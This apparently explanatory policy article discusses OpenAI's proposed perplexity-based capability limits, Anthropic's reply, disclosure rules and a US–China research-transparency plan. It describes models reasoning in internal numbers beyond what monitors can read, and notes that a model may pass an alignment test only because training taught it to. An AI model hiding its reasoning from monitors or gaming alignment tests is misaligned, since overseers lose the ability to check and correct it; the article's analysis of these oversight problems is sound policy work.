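On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but labs could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web covered the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

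Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three successive predictions. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that on average it did as well as someone choosing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would stop labs from going below a certain number.

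Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which makes models better at tasks in ways the limit would not measure.

A limit of this kind barely restricts the architecture. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and in Kaplan's own 2020 research a 6-layer transformer had almost the same loss as a 48-layer one. The two networks would therefore be nearly identical under the limit, even though the deeper one can do far more without writing anything down.

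The limit might even make opaque designs more attractive. A lab at the limit would look for improvements that don't reduce perplexity, which could include teaching a model to reason in its internal numbers during reinforcement learning. But models with lower perplexity tend to do better without written reasoning, so keeping perplexity higher might slow the loss of monitorability for a while.

The conditions for passing a limit seem more promising than the limit itself. Under Pachocki's version, labs would have to reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI before going further. A developer with readable models might reach it sooner, which would give it a competitive reason to keep them readable. This would work only if the milestone measured what a monitor can detect and the labs let someone else check it.

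### Would rules freeze a poor design?

A law that banned latent reasoning would protect today's transformers, which nobody chose for their safety, and could block a better architecture. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, doesn't rely on a written chain of thought for its safety, so a rule requiring one would not account for its approach to safety. Regulators would also have to keep updating the law, because a numerical limit, such as a maximum depth, may be obsolete within a year or two.

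Shah and Dragan's approach mostly avoids the problem, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't prohibit any architecture. Deciding what counts as proof is still difficult. Cotra, who has run a review of the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, thinks people are already too quick to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could disprove, and a model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to. She would rather make the evidence public first.

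The Institute for Law & AI recommends something similar for AI policy in general. In "Radical Optionality" (LawAI, 2026), Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating now, but quickly build the expertise, information sources and legal powers to act later. The institute also proposes passing a rule immediately but delaying its effect until complying is cheap. In its example, a rule about dangerous models would take effect only once software could identify them with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 a model.

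A trigger like that would suit many other rules better, because measuring the monitorability of an unfamiliar architecture may become easy only after companies have adopted it and have products, customers and engineers that depend on it. Disclosure rules avoid this problem, so they are probably the right place to start. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford defends transparency rules because they only request information and don't tell companies what to do, though this is also their weakness.

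### Could disclosure give away trade secrets?

Redwood concedes that some secrets would get out. A rival could copy an architecture from a detailed description, or use a model's full chains of thought to train its own model. Those chains also sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to evaluators, governments and accredited researchers.

Disclosing a model's depth reveals much less. Redwood Research suggests that a company could report it as a multiple of some public model's depth. A rival told that a model is "twice as deep" couldn't tell whether it has twice as many layers or runs the same layers twice. Pachocki has already published a figure of this kind for Astra without apparent harm to OpenAI.

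Someone still has to check the figure. Redwood thinks an evaluator could do so without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report a false claim. But that only works if employees believe they can talk to an evaluator without losing their jobs. After the October 2026 firings, whatever the real reason for them, some at OpenAI may well doubt it. Legal protection for such conversations would probably improve disclosure more than another reporting template would.

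### What if China doesn't follow?

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose best models are already close behind American ones. If latent reasoning is much more efficient, restricting it in one country might only lead developers elsewhere to build it instead.

How serious this is depends on the size of the gain, and a rough calculation helps. Suppose that a leading company's computing grows fourfold each year, about the rate at which Anthropic's spending has grown. A design that does the same work with 20% less computation is worth a factor of 1.25, and growth supplies that much in

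log 1.25 ÷ log 4 = 0.16 years,

or about two months. By the same formula a gain of 3.1 times, which Vegesna and Dahal project for much deeper networks, is worth almost 10 months. A tenfold gain is worth about 20. If the American lead is around six months, the United States could give up the first on its own and stay ahead, but not the second or third. The figures are crude, since better hardware isn't the only thing that moves a developer forward. They do suggest that a national rule is much more realistic now, while the gain from hidden reasoning is small, than it will be if the technique improves.

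A larger gain would need an agreement with China. LawAI sees a conflict between the two policies that safety advocates usually recommend, restricting China's access to advanced chips and negotiating a slowdown. While China is short of chips, better algorithms are its best chance of catching up. If it agreed to limit research on algorithms while the chip restrictions stayed, it would accept permanent second place, so it would do better to refuse. LawAI concludes that the United States should offer to lift the restrictions in return for a joint limit on this research, much as Cold War arms treaties gave each side roughly equal numbers of warheads.

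The same reasoning applies to architecture, because a country with too few chips needs more efficient designs. China would have little reason to give up latent reasoning unless it got something valuable in return. Many Americans would consider equal access to chips too large a concession, and LawAI expects strong resistance.

An agreement about architecture would also be difficult to enforce, since inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can't see from outside how many times a model loops. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes an extreme solution in its *Plan A*. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, under this plan, the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research, including training code and architecture designs. Anything one researcher could see would be visible to everyone. If either country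 disliked what the other was building, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

This would let governments rule out a dangerous architecture before anyone had built it at full scale, which none of the milder proposals can do. It would also require companies to show everything to their main foreign rivals, although these companies won't publish even the number of layers in their models.
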